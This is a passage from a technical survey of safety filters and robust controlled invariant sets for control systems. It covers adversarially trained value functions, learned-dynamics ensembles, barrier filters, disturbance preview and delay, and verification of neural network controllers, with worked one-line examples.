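The fan test shows that monitoring can help when the real disturbance exceeds the assumed one, but a few flights with a two-variable model do not establish how often it does.

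### Training an adversary with the controller

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the grid calculation and the Gaussian process scale poorly to larger systems. Schoellig and colleagues describe two kinds of safety filter that avoid the grid. A barrier function is usually easier to compute but generally certifies only part of the maximal set. A predictive filter plans a backup trajectory into a small, known invariant set at every step, which moves computation from design time to operation. Another option is to train neural networks to approximate the value function.

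*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains three networks for this purpose. The first estimates the worst future margin for a given state, input and disturbance. The second, a safety controller, chooses inputs to increase this estimate, and the third, an adversary, chooses disturbances to reduce it. After each sampled step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the smaller of the present margin and the estimated margin at the next state, with a small discount. Li and colleagues prove that an exact version of the procedure converges to the optimal value for systems with finitely many states and inputs, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

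A separate task controller learns to earn reward while keeping the estimated margin at zero or above. Because the safety requirement is part of training, no supervisor overrides the controller afterwards.

Li and colleagues first checked the learned set on a double integrator, whose exact set is known. They limited the input to 1 and the disturbance to 0.5, and required position and speed each to stay within 2 of zero. The disturbance roughly doubles the distance needed to stop from a given speed. The learned boundaries closely matched the exact ones with and without the disturbance.

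They then tested two larger systems: a cart that had to reach a target while keeping its pole within 0.2 radians of upright, and a quadrotor, simulated in two dimensions, that had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. They compared the new method with two baselines, one that limited the average cost of violations and one that learned an invariant set without considering disturbances. Against the trained adversary, the new method learned controllers with zero violations, while both baselines violated the limits substantially. The paper shows these results as training curves over five random seeds and doesn't give violation rates for the baselines. Without disturbances, the new method earned about as much reward as the baselines.

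Violations during training were considerable, so Li and colleagues recommend training only in a simulator. The 2017 framework, by contrast, protected a real quadrotor while it learned. The test also used the adversary from the new method's own training, which the baselines had not been trained against.

The adversary is also limited because it responds to the safety controller, not to the task controller's input. In the one-line system, suppose it has learned to choose d = 0.3 at x = 0.1, and the task controller applies u = −0.9. The predicted next state is 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.4, which is safe. But a disturbance of −0.3 would take the state to −1, outside the maximal RCIS.

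### Learning the dynamics and their uncertainty

Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, kept the grid calculation but replaced the model with an *ensemble* of five neural networks, all trained to predict how the state changes. The average of their predictions serves as the model, and the disturbance bound at each state is three standard deviations of those predictions.

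The bound also depends on the input, because the networks may give different estimates of how strongly the controls act. If these estimates differ so much that an input might move the system in the wrong direction, the safest choice can be to apply no input. A simpler method treats the error as a separate disturbance with the size it would have at full input, even when the input is zero. This can make the safe set unnecessarily small.

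The first test was a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 0.6π radians (108 degrees) of upright for 0.7 seconds. With 300 training samples, the results were as follows:

| Treatment of model error | Resulting safe set |
|---|---|
| Ensemble bound that depends on state and input | Entirely inside the true safe set |
| None, average prediction only | Includes states outside the true safe set |
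| One bound for all states, from conformal prediction | Empty |
| Bound that depends on state but not input | Smaller than with the full ensemble bound |

*Conformal prediction* uses errors on held-out data to find a bound that covers a chosen proportion of new errors, here 95%. The bound was the same at every state, so regions with large errors made it too wide everywhere else.

Wang and colleagues also tested a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, carrying a load and modeled with four state variables. The robot moved at constant speed and had to turn to stay inside a rectangular area. They trained the ensemble on 120 runs of about five seconds each. The safety controller based on the average prediction failed to keep the robot in the area from two starting points in its own safe set, which shows that the set was too large. The controller with the ensemble bound succeeded from two nearby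 points in its smaller set. Because the starting points differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the controller.

In another test, the robot started from the same state under each of two supervisors. The supervisor based on a standard car model let the robot leave the area, while the one based on the ensemble kept it inside. Each result is again from a single run.

The formal guarantee holds only if the real errors stay within the ensemble bound. Five networks trained on the same data can make similar but wrong predictions, so three standard deviations of their predictions do not correspond to a 99.7% probability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may not match the real errors and that the method does not scale well to more dimensions.

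### Correcting the controller earlier

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, which Fisac co-wrote, combines an adversarially trained value function with a more gradual filter. A *barrier function* h is zero or positive in the safe set and limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary. The filter changes the learned controller's output as little as needed to keep the worst-case next value of h above a chosen fraction of its current value.

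For the one-line system, we can use h = 0.7 − |x| and require h to keep at least half its value at each step. The table compares this barrier filter with the switching supervisor from the start of this section, for the controller u = −1.2x.

| State x | Controller's output | Switching supervisor | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.4 |
| 0.54 | −0.648 | −1 | −0.76 |

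The barrier filter intervenes earlier but changes the input less when it does.

Earlier robust barrier functions usually needed equations for the system's dynamics and often covered only part of the maximal safe set. The 2026 paper proves that the exact value function is a valid barrier function on the whole maximal safe set. Its method estimates the value directly from the state, the input and the disturbance, so the filter doesn't need equations for the dynamics, and a simulator is enough for training. Unlike the adversary of Li and colleagues, the new adversary receives the input before it chooses a disturbance, and it trains against controllers from many runs.

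The first experiment used a pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright. The learned set nearly matched the maximal set from a grid calculation and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed barrier functions. When the pendulum is upright, the hand-designed functions permit angular speeds of up to about 0.5 and 1 radian per second, but an energy calculation with the paper's equations shows that full torque can stop the pendulum within the 60-degree limit from about 3 radians per second, even under the worst disturbance. All three filters kept the pendulum safe in all 20 runs from near the edges of their own sets, so the learned filter's advantage was the size of its set.

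The larger experiment simulated a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with 36 state variables and 12 inputs. The adversary could push any part of its torso in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons. A trial counted as a failure if a monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The paper reports these results over 50 trials:

| Controller | Safe trials | Violations |
|---|---|---|
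| No filter | 16% | 84% |
| Switching supervisor | 38% | 62% |
| Learned barrier filter | 100% | 0% |

The switching supervisor intervened only at the last moment, when errors in the learned value function left it little room to recover. It also alternated rapidly between the two controllers, which often stopped the robot from making progress. The barrier filter made smaller corrections, and the robot kept walking.

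This system is much larger than the quadrotor model of 2017, but the comparison gives the barrier filter an advantage. To check an input, the filter predicts the disturbance with the same network that the experiment uses as the attacker, so it has an accurate prediction of each push, which it would not have against a different opponent. Even against this opponent, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

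### A learned set may not be invariant

The quadruped's switching supervisor failed in 62% of trials, even though the same rule with an exact value function would never fail under the assumed disturbances. A small error at the boundary of the safe set can cause failure. In the one-line system, suppose a network estimates the edge of the safe set as 0.705 instead of 0.7. From 0.705, a constant disturbance of 0.3 moves the state to 0.71, 0.72 and then 0.74, and pushes it past the limit of 2 at the ninth step, even with full opposing input.

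Making the set smaller does not always solve the problem, because a subset of an RCIS is not always an RCIS. The interval from −0.2 to 0.2 is inside the maximal set, but a disturbance of 0.3 can push the state out of the interval in one step.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* acknowledges that its proofs do not apply directly once a network approximates the value function. It suggests that engineers can check the network after training, either with statistical tests or by simulating the next few seconds against an adversary before accepting an input. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly treats a learned barrier function as a good candidate for certification, then searches for a set on which a formal proof succeeds. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*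 (2026) uses counterexamples from across the state space to improve the network before the final proof. Its model of the dynamics is also a neural network, so the proof applies to the real system only if the model's error is bounded.

Statistical checks give a weaker result. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction to shrink the learned set until, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen fraction of its states are unsafe. This fraction may differ from the fraction of unsafe states among those a supervisor encounters. In the one-line example, 0.7% of the learned interval from −0.705 to 0.705 is unsafe, so the interval meets a 1% limit. But the unsafe states are at the edges, where a persistent disturbance pushes the system.

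### A trained adversary may miss the worst disturbance

Neural network training usually adjusts a disturbance in small steps, so the adversary can settle on one that is more harmful than similar disturbances but not the most harmful overall. In the one-line system with disturbances of up to 0.45, the maximal RCIS runs from −0.55 to 0.55. Suppose an input gives 2x + u = 0.2. The disturbance −0.45 takes the state to −0.25, and any slightly different disturbance leaves it closer to zero. An adversary that has settled on −0.45 therefore finds no danger, even though a disturbance of 0.45 takes the state to 0.65, outside the safe set.

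Researchers have tried to make the adversary stronger. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes how ISAACS, a 2023 training method, updates the adversary more often than the controller and keeps a collection of past opponents, so the controller is less likely to learn a defense against only one of them. *MADR* (2025) argues that this kind of training can be unstable or need too many samples. *MAGICS* (2024) addresses the instability with a training method that has a convergence proof.

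The 2026 barrier paper relies on this result, but describes the solution as only locally optimal. It also proves that if an input is safe against a locally optimal adversary, it is safe against adversary networks with nearly the same parameters. Neither result rules out a very different disturbance that is worse, such as 0.45 in the example.

Testing against an independent opponent makes the evidence stronger. *ConDR* (2026) applies one fixed, trained adversary to all the filters in two pursuit problems, and also uses a simple pursuer that always turns towards its target. With no filter, the target collided in 17.8% of runs against the simple pursuer and 21.5% against the trained adversary in the smaller problem, and in 14.0% and 16.0% in the larger one. All these runs began in states that a reference calculation had confirmed as safe, so a better controller could have avoided the collisions.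 The trained adversary caused more collisions than the simple pursuer, but this does not show that it was the worst possible adversary.

For the two-variable pendulum, the 2026 barrier paper could calculate the worst disturbance for each filter on a grid. This calculation is impractical for the 36-variable quadruped, so the quadruped's 100% success rate applies only to one trained opponent, not to every push of up to 50 newtons.

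## 2019 to 2023: sets for controllers that can see disturbances coming

The worst-case sets behind these supervisors assume that the controller chooses an input before it knows the disturbance. A car with a forward camera often has more information. A supervisor that ignores the camera overrides inputs that are safe on the road ahead and rejects states from which the car could still recover. In papers published between 2019 and 2023, Zexiang Liu, Necmiye Ozay and a co-author worked out how the safe set changes when a controller knows some disturbances in advance.

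### What a controller can know in advance

A camera can measure a bend's curvature before the car reaches it, and a map can supply it even earlier. Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020), in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Input Delays*, apply this idea to a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Based on Michigan's road design manual, they assume that following the road requires a turning rate of at most 0.05 radians per second, which corresponds to a bend with a 600 m radius. Similarly, a laser scanner on a wind turbine can detect a gust before it reaches the blades.

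A planned path is known in advance too, since the planning software has already computed it. To treat the path as a disturbance, the designer replaces the state with the tracking error. Suppose the one-line system, next x = 2x + u + d, has to follow a reference r. The error e = x − r then obeys

next e = 2e + u + d + (2r − next r).

The term in brackets shifts the error, and the controller does not set it, so it acts as a disturbance. For example, holding the reference at 0.1 has the same effect on the error as a constant disturbance of 0.1.

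Liu and Ozay (2023) do something similar for a two-legged robot whose planner specifies a reference path for the zero-moment point, the point on the ground about which the robot does not tip. They model the reference r as next r = 0.15r + d with |d| ≤ 0.085, which keeps r within 0.1 of zero. Knowing the next few values of r then gives the next few values of d.

### The preview-augmented system

With p-step preview, the controller knows the current disturbance and the following p − 1 before it acts. Liu and Ozay add these values, d₁ to dₚ, to the state. For the one-line system with two steps of preview, the result is

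next x = 2x + u + d₁

next d₁ = d₂

next d₂ = d

At each step, the first disturbance in the list acts on x, the others move up one place, and a new value d, which the controller has not yet seen, fills the last place. The limits on x and u stay the same. The listed disturbances only have to lie in D, because the controller cannot influence them.

This is an ordinary system with state (x, d₁, …, dₚ), so the definition of an RCIS applies unchanged. A controller that uses preview is a state-feedback controller for this system. The maximal RCIS therefore contains every combination of state and preview from which some controller can guarantee safety, if the previewed values are exact.

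The designer still assumes worst-case disturbances beyond the preview. Each unseen disturbance enters at the end of the list and reaches x only p steps later, so the controller has time to prepare. With p = 1, the controller chooses its input after seeing the disturbance, as in Aubin's discriminating domains.

### The one-line system with preview

Let z be the value that the state would reach after p steps if the controller applied no input. For p = 1, z is 2x + d₁. One step later, it is 2(2x + u + d₁) + d, which equals 2z + 2u + d. For general p, the same substitution gives

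next z = 2z + 2ᵖu + d.

The controller acts p steps before the unseen disturbance does, and the system doubles the effect of the controller's input at each step. An input limit of 1 is therefore equivalent to a limit of 2ᵖ against a disturbance that is still at most 0.3.

The rest of the calculation is the same as without preview. If z lies in an interval of half-width s, the strongest input and the worst disturbance take the upper end to 2s − 2ᵖ + 0.3, which must not exceed s. The largest possible half-width is therefore 2ᵖ − 0.3. Dividing by 2ᵖ gives the condition for a state and its preview to be in the maximal RCIS:

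|x + d₁/2 + d₂/4 + … + dₚ/2ᵖ| ≤ 1 − 0.3/2ᵖ.

Liu and Ozay proved this formula in 2021 for any growth factor above 1, as long as the state limits are wide enough and the interval for z is at least as wide as the spread of the unseen disturbance. Later disturbances count for less because the controller has more time to counter them.

With one step of preview, x = 1 is safe if d₁ = −0.3, because 1 − 0.15 equals the bound of 0.85. The strongest downward input then takes the state to 2 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is in the classical set. If d₁ is zero, x = 1 is not safe, because the same input only keeps the state at 1, and the next disturbance may push it up.

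Whether a state is safe can therefore depend on the preview. The table gives the half-widths of the set of states that are safe for at least one preview and the set that are safe for every preview, for disturbances of up to 0.3 and up to 0.6.

| Steps of preview | Some preview, d up to 0.3 | Every preview, d up to 0.3 | Some preview, d up to 0.6 | Every preview, d up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
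| 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.225 | 0.7 | 1.45 | 0.4 |
| Limit | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

For the smaller disturbances, preview adds only states that are safe when the coming disturbances are favorable. None of these states is safe for every disturbance sequence the controller might see, because from any x above 0.7, even a controller that knows about a constant disturbance of 0.3 in advance cannot stay safe.

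For the larger disturbances, the classical set is empty, but one step of preview keeps the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 safe, as in the earlier comparison of seen and unseen disturbances. At the upper end of the interval, with d₁ = 0.6, full opposing input gives 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, so the state stays in the interval. With the same actuator, one step of preview raises the largest disturbance for which a safe set exists from 0.5 to 1.

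Preview also gives a supervisor more inputs to choose from. Suppose x = 0.6 and the next two disturbances are both −0.3. The controller u = −1.2x, which failed earlier, outputs −0.72.

| Preview used by the supervisor | Safe inputs at x = 0.6 | Is −0.72 safe? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to −0.8 | no |
| One step | −1 to −0.2 | yes |
| Two steps | −1 to 0.1 | yes |

The supervisor without preview overrides an output that would take the state to only 0.18. Liu and Ozay prove in general that a longer preview never removes a safe input.

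### Bounds from both sides

The preview set is hard to compute directly, because each step of preview adds one variable per disturbance. Liu and Ozay therefore bound it between two sets that are easier to compute.

The inner bound comes from the classical set. A controller can ignore its preview, so any state in the classical set is safe with any list of previewed disturbances. More generally, a state that is safe with a particular short preview stays safe when that preview becomes longer.

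The outer bound is the *disturbance-collaborative set*. To find it, the designer treats the disturbance as a second input, which the controller chooses from D, and computes the maximal control invariant set. For the one-line system with |d| ≤ 0.3, the two inputs together can move the state by up to 1.3, so the set runs from −1.3 to 1.3.

With C₀ for the classical set, Cₚ for the preview set, K for the disturbance-collaborative set and Dᵖ for all possible lists of p disturbances, the inclusions are

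C₀ × Dᵖ ⊆ Cₚ ⊆ K × Dᵖ.

The symbol × pairs every state in the first set with every list in the second. The right-hand inclusion holds because, for any combination in Cₚ, some input u keeps the next combination in Cₚ. In the collaborative system, the controller can reach the same next state by applying u and setting its second input to d₁. The states that occur in Cₚ therefore form a control invariant set of the collaborative system, and K contains every such set.

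A state outside K, such as x = 1.5 in the one-line system, is unsafe however far ahead the controller can see. A state inside K can also be unsafe. Liu and Ozay give the example next x = u + d, where the state and input must each stay between −1 and 1 and the disturbance can reach 5. A disturbance chosen to help could always cancel the input, so K runs from −1 to 1. But if d = 5, the next state is at least 4 for any allowed input, so the preview set is empty for any length of preview.

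Even where preview helps, the resulting set may remain smaller than K however long the preview is. In the one-line system, the state 1.3 stays within the limits only if every future disturbance is −0.3. No finite preview can show that this will happen, so the half-widths in the table approach 1.3 without reaching it.

The two bounds help a designer decide whether a longer preview is worth the computing time. If C₀ × Dᵖ and K × Dᵖ have nearly the same volume, even unlimited preview can add little. If their volumes differ greatly, preview may help, but the example with disturbances of up to 5 shows that it does not always help.

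### Preview and delay

The outer bound K × Dᵖ does not account for the fact that the controller already knows the first p disturbances and cannot change them. In 2023, Liu and Ozay found a tighter bound by treating the disturbance as a second input in the preview-augmented system instead of the original one. A value chosen for this input joins the end of the list of previewed disturbances and affects the state only p steps later. Preview of a disturbance thus becomes delay in a helpful input. They call this correspondence the duality between preview and delay.

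The resulting set contains the combinations from which the controller can bring the state into K while the p listed disturbances act. Once the designer has computed K, this takes only p further predecessor steps. For the one-line system, it gives

|x + d₁/2 + … + dₚ/2ᵖ| ≤ 1 + 0.3/2ᵖ.

The exact condition has a minus sign in place of the plus. With three steps of preview, the tighter outer bound is 1.0375, already close to the exact value of 0.9625.

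Delay in the controller's real input has the opposite effect to preview. Suppose that each input to the one-line system takes effect one step late:

next x = 2x + (previous u) + d.

When the controller chooses u, it can only predict the state on which u will act. Without preview, this prediction is y = 2x + (previous u), and next y = 2y + u + 2d. The error in the prediction doubles before the controller can respond, so a disturbance of up to 0.3 acts like one of up to 0.6, and the maximal RCIS is empty. If the controller knows the current disturbance, d₁, it can include it in the prediction, and this one step of preview makes up for the one-step delay. The equation becomes next y = 2y + u + d, and the controller can keep y between −0.7 and 0.7.

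Liu and colleagues extend this calculation to any linear system whose preview is no longer than its delay. They run the set iteration on the predicted state, which has no more variables than the original state, and add the conditions that keep the system within its limits until the first new input takes effect. The result is exactly the maximal RCIS of the much larger system whose state includes every delayed input and every previewed disturbance.

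Their test system has one state variable, which grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. The limits are 32 for the state, 20 for the input and 2 for the disturbance.

| Delay (steps) | Shortest preview with a safe set | Time, predicted state | Time, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 s | 0.6 s |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 s | 7.8 s |
| 10 | 6 | 1.2 s | 98 s |
| 15 | 11 | 1.7 s | 526 s |
| 20 | 16 | 3.0 s | 1,622 s |

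When the delay is 5 steps or more, the preview has to cover all but four of them. Each uncovered step multiplies the unseen disturbance by 1.5, so it reaches about 10.1 after four steps and 15.2 after five. With an input limit of 20, the controller can handle at most 20/1.5, or about 13.3, so no safe set exists if five steps are uncovered.

They also computed the set for a car at 30 m/s whose steering acts one second late. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the delay is 10 steps, and the safe set is empty unless the controller knows the road's curvature at least 8 steps (24 m) ahead. The calculation took 249 seconds for a system with 22 variables: four for the car, ten for the delayed steering commands and eight for the curvature.

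In a simulation with steadily varying curvature, a supervisor based on this set kept the car within its limits. A second supervisor, based on a set computed without accounting for delay or preview, let the car leave the limits after 4.9 seconds. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of preview because the second set also ignored the delay.

### When the sensor measures only part of the disturbance

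A camera can measure a bend ahead but not a sudden crosswind. The 2020 method allows for both by including one disturbance with preview and one without. In the prediction, the system amplifies the unmeasured disturbance over the whole delay, but the previewed one only over the part the preview does not cover.

Partial preview can be enough even without a delay. Suppose the disturbance in the one-line system is the sum of a measured part of up to 0.2 and an unmeasured part of up to 0.4. The total can reach 0.6, for which the classical set is empty. But from any state between −0.4 and 0.4, the controller can cancel both the doubled state and the measured part with an input of at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The next state then equals the unmeasured part, so it also lies between −0.4 and 0.4. If the unmeasured part could reach 0.5 and the measured part only 0.1, no such set would exist.

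### How quickly longer preview stops helping

Liu and Ozay define the *safety regret* of p-step preview to measure how much a longer preview could still help. It is the Hausdorff distance between the set of states that are safe for at least one list of p disturbances and the limit of these sets as p grows. Since the limit contains the p-step set, the regret is the greatest distance from any state in the limit to the p-step set. In the one-line system with |d| ≤ 0.3, it is 1.3 minus the half-width of the p-step set, or 0.6/2ᵖ.

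Their main theorem states that, for linear systems, the regret shrinks at least exponentially as p increases, and that the limit is the disturbance-collaborative set. It requires four assumptions:

- The constraint set and D are convex and compact.
- The input and the disturbance, acting together, can stabilize the system.
- There is an equilibrium strictly inside the limits on state, input and disturbance, and for some starting horizon p₀ its state is safe for at least one preview.
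- All states sufficiently close to that equilibrium are also safe for at least one preview.

The last assumption is unnecessary if the input and disturbance together can steer the system from any state to any other. The example with disturbances of up to 5 fails the third assumption, because its preview sets are always empty.

The proof enlarges the set of safe states step by step. Suppose that some input and some disturbance take the system from x to a state that is safe for a list of p disturbances. Then x is safe for the list of p + 1 disturbances made by adding that disturbance to the front. Each extra step of preview therefore adds every state from which a helpful disturbance could bring the system into the previous set. In the one-line system, each step increases a half-width of s to at least (s + 1.3)/2, which gives the sequence 0.7, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.225 and halves the gap to 1.3 each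 time.

For systems with several variables, Liu and Ozay look for a scaled-down copy of K from which the two inputs together can bring the state to the equilibrium in N steps. If the copy is γ times the size of K, every N further steps of preview remove at least a fraction γ of the remaining gap, measured as a proportion of K. In the one-line system, N is 1 and γ is 1/2, because a combined push of 1.3 brings any state within 0.65 of zero to zero in one step. The bound is exact for that system but can be loose in general.

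The regret can also reach zero at a finite horizon. Liu and Ozay found that, with p₀ = 0, it does so after 7 steps for a car at 30 m/s with the curvature term limited to 0.05, and after 10 steps for the two-legged robot.

Even when the regret is zero, a longer preview may still enlarge the range of safe inputs or make a state safe for more of the previews that the controller could encounter. This is because the measure counts a state as safe if even one possible preview makes it safe. For the same reason, a particular car may rarely receive the benefit implied by the measure. In the one-line system with disturbances of up to 0.3, the regret falls towards zero while the interval that is safe for every preview stays at 0.7.

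Liu and Ozay had already found a class of systems for which the whole preview set stops growing. These systems are in Brunovsky form, where each variable takes its neighbor's value, and they have a fixed range for every state variable and no limit on the input. If the chain has n variables, preview beyond n steps adds no safe states, though one further step can still add safe inputs.

The example is a chain of ten variables, each limited to the range from −1 to 1 and subject to an independent disturbance of up to c. An input travels down the whole chain and picks up a disturbance at every position. Without preview, the controller has to leave room for ten unseen disturbances in either direction, so a safe set exists only if c is at most 0.1. With preview of all ten, it can choose the input so that the successive values are centered between the limits. Then only the difference between the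 first and last values matters. It is at most 9c and has to fit into a range of width 2, so c can be as large as 2/9, or about 0.22. Six steps of preview are enough to reach this value, and further preview does not increase it.

### Planning to end in the classical set

Many controllers use preview without computing a preview set. In model predictive control, the controller plans its inputs over the next p steps, applies the first one and then plans again. To ensure a safe plan always exists, the designer can require each plan to end in a classical RCIS. The controller would then be safe even if it received no preview after the plan ended.

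This requirement can rule out states that the full preview set contains. Liu and Ozay prove that, under similar assumptions, this loss also shrinks exponentially with the length of the plan. For a wind turbine with lidar, they calculate that four steps are enough for the set of feasible starting states to reach the disturbance-collaborative set.

In the one-line system with |d| ≤ 0.3, the method finds the whole preview set, because the controller can bring the state into the interval from −0.7 to 0.7 after p steps exactly when the state and its preview satisfy the formula for that set. With |d| ≤ 0.6, the classical set is empty, so a plan has no set to end in. The method then fails at every horizon, even though one step of preview is enough to keep the system safe. The proof assumes an equilibrium inside the classical set, which excludes this case.

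### The lane-keeping test

The 2021 paper includes a simulation of a car traveling at 30 m/s. The car's center had to stay within 0.9 m of the lane's center, and its heading within 0.05 radians of the road's direction. The curvature term was at most 0.04 radians per second, which corresponds to a bend radius of at least 750 m. The controller had a five-step preview of this term.

Liu and Ozay computed the classical set for the four state variables and combined it with all possible five-step previews. They used the result as a seed and grew it for ten iterations in nine dimensions. The final set was larger than the seed, though not necessarily maximal. They then chose a starting state and preview whose combination was in the final set but not in the seed.

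From this start, they ran the same linear controller under two supervisors. Each replaced the controller's output with the closest input that its set allowed. If the set allowed none, the supervisor passed on the original output, clipped to the steering limits. The supervisor with preview kept the car in its lane for the whole simulation, whereas under the supervisor without preview the car left the lane at the second time step. (The original caption assigns the preview set to both paths, which Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Structure in Safety Control*, corrects.)

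The starting state was outside the maximal RCIS without preview, so the supervisor without preview had no safe input at the first step. It passed on the linear controller's output instead of making the strongest correction it could. The test confirms that the preview set contains useful extra states, but it used only one starting state, so it does not show how often a car would be in one of them. The model also allowed steering of up to 90 degrees, compared with about 15 degrees in the model of Chou and colleagues, so the sets may include recoveries that a real car could not perform.

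### Warnings instead of measurements

A sensor may report that a bend is coming without giving its exact curvature. In *Safety Control with Preview Automaton*, Liu and Ozay (2019) model such information by dividing the disturbance into ranges, called modes. The controller always knows the current mode but not the exact disturbance within it.

A *preview automaton* is a diagram of the modes and the possible switches between them. Each switch has a preview time, which is how many steps in advance a sensor detects it. Each mode has a least holding time, which is the minimum number of steps it lasts. The diagram can therefore exclude sequences that the classical theory must cover, such as a road that alternates between sharp left and sharp right bends at every step.

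The preview time may vary, for example because a camera's range depends on the weather. Liu and Ozay prove that only the shortest possible preview time for each switch affects the safe set. A controller warned earlier does at least as well, because it can wait and then act as if the warning had just arrived. But it cannot rely on early warnings, because the next one may come with only the shortest notice. If a camera usually detects a bend ten steps ahead but sometimes only two, the safe set is the same as if it always detected bends two steps ahead.

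The algorithm computes one safe set per mode, starting with all the allowed states:

1. For each possible next mode, find the states from which the controller can reach that mode's current set in the number of steps that the warning gives.
2. Find the largest set in which the controller can wait for a warning while remaining ready for every possible switch.
3. Work backward through the rest of the holding time, since the controller does not have to be ready until a warning can arrive.
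4. Repeat for all modes until no set changes.

If the algorithm stops, its sets are the largest possible. As in the classical iteration, it may not stop when the states are continuous.

In the paper's smallest example, a system must be in one state during the first mode and in a different state during the second. Without warning, a switch always leaves the system in the wrong state, so no starting state is safe. With one step of warning, the controller can move the system in time, and each mode then has one safe state.

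Preview appears to make a bigger difference in the cruise-control example, where a car has to keep its speed between 31.95 and 32 m/s on a road whose slope is within half a degree of −30, 0 or 30 degrees. If the slope can be anything between −30.5 and 30.5 degrees and the controller has no information about it, the maximal RCIS is empty. With a preview automaton that gives one step of warning and has a holding time of two steps, every allowed speed is safe in every mode.

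The difference follows from the paper's numbers. In one step of 0.1 seconds, an unknown slope can change the speed by about 0.5 m/s in either direction, but the allowed speed range is only 0.05 m/s wide. Once the controller knows which of the three slope ranges applies, the uncertainty falls below 0.02 m/s, and the engine and brakes can cancel the rest. Knowing the current mode is therefore enough here, and the safe sets would be the same if the sensor gave no warning of the next mode.

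The lane-keeping example does depend on timing. Liu and Ozay divide the curvature term, up to 0.06 radians per second, into five equal ranges and let the road switch only between neighboring ones. With a holding time of two steps, a one-step warning gives a larger set than the classical one, and a second step of warning enlarges it further, but by less. Lengthening the holding time from one step to five matters more than lengthening the warning. With a holding time of five steps, increasing the warning from one step to five leaves the sets for the three middle ranges numerically unchanged and enlarges the other two only slightly.

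## 2018 to 2026: checking a neural controller against an invariant set

A supervisor checks a learned controller's output one state at a time, while the system runs. Engineers can also check a network in advance, at every state of an invariant set. A network that passes needs no supervisor, provided the model and the disturbance bound are correct.

### One step is enough

At state x, the network produces the input N(x). The network passes on a set C of allowed states if, for every x in C and every d in D, the input N(x) is allowed and the next state f(x, N(x), d) is in C. C is then a robust positively invariant set for the network. This one-step condition guarantees safety for unlimited time from any state in C, because it applies again at each state that follows.

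In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use an invariant set to avoid following a controller over long runs. They note that the running time of methods that do so generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. With an invariant set, they need to look only one step ahead. Engineers must instead compute the set, but they do this once and then reuse it for every controller they want to check.

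For a linear system and a polytope Hx ≤ h, the condition on the next state is H(Ax + B·N(x)) ≤ h′, where h′ leaves room for the worst disturbance, as in the predecessor calculation. This leaves only linear inequalities between the network's inputs and outputs, with no disturbance term. For the one-line system and its maximal RCIS, the network passes if N(x) is between −1 and 1 and 2x + N(x) is between −0.4 and 0.4 for every x between −0.7 and 0.7.

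A successful check is valid however the engineer obtained C, as long as C contains only allowed states. If a mistake in the computation produced a set that is not an RCIS, every controller will fail the check, even a safe one.

Failures depend more on the choice of C. The controller u = −1.5x, clipped to [−1, 1], passes the check on the maximal RCIS of the one-line system. It fails on the smaller RCIS from −0.3 to 0.3, because a disturbance of 0.3 can take the state from 0.3 to 0.45. The controller is still safe from every state in the smaller set, since it keeps the state within the maximal one.

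A proof on a small set covers only the starting states in that set, so a controller can also pass the check and still fail from a state outside it. The controller u = −2x, clipped to [−0.6, 0.6], passes on the interval from −0.3 to 0.3 because it cancels the doubled state there. But from x = 0.4, a constant disturbance of 0.3 takes the state to 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.9 and 3.5.

The maximal RCIS covers the most starting states but leaves little room for error at its edges. At x = 0.7, only u = −1 is safe, so an output of −0.99 fails by 0.01. Clipping the network's output at the actuator limit helps, because the output can then reach the limit exactly. An engineer can also check against a slightly smaller RCIS, such as the interval from −0.65 to 0.65, where the safe inputs at the upper end run from −1 to −0.95.

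### How a neural network verifier works

A neural network verifier is a program that checks whether a network's outputs satisfy given constraints for every input in a region. The engineer enters the negation of the desired property, which here is that the network's output violates at least one of the inequalities at some state in C. The verifier either finds such a state or proves that none exists.

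Many controllers use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A small example has two of them, relu(x) and relu(−x), and the output

u = −1.6 relu(x) + 1.6 relu(−x),

which equals −1.6x. Suppose an engineer wants to check this network on the RCIS from −0.6 to 0.6, where a safe input keeps 2x + u between −0.3 and 0.3.

*Bound propagation* computes bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer. With x between −0.6 and 0.6, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.6, so u lies between −0.96 and 0.96. Since 2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, the sum 2x + u lies between −2.16 and 2.16.

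This range is too wide to prove anything, but it doesn't reveal a fault either. The calculation combines values that cannot occur together, such as x = 0.6 and relu(−x) = 0.6.

*Splitting* removes these impossible combinations. If x is at least 0, relu(x) equals x and relu(−x) is 0, so 2x + u equals 0.4x and lies between 0 and 0.24. If x is at most 0, the sum lies between −0.24 and 0. Both ranges fit between −0.3 and 0.3, so the network passes.

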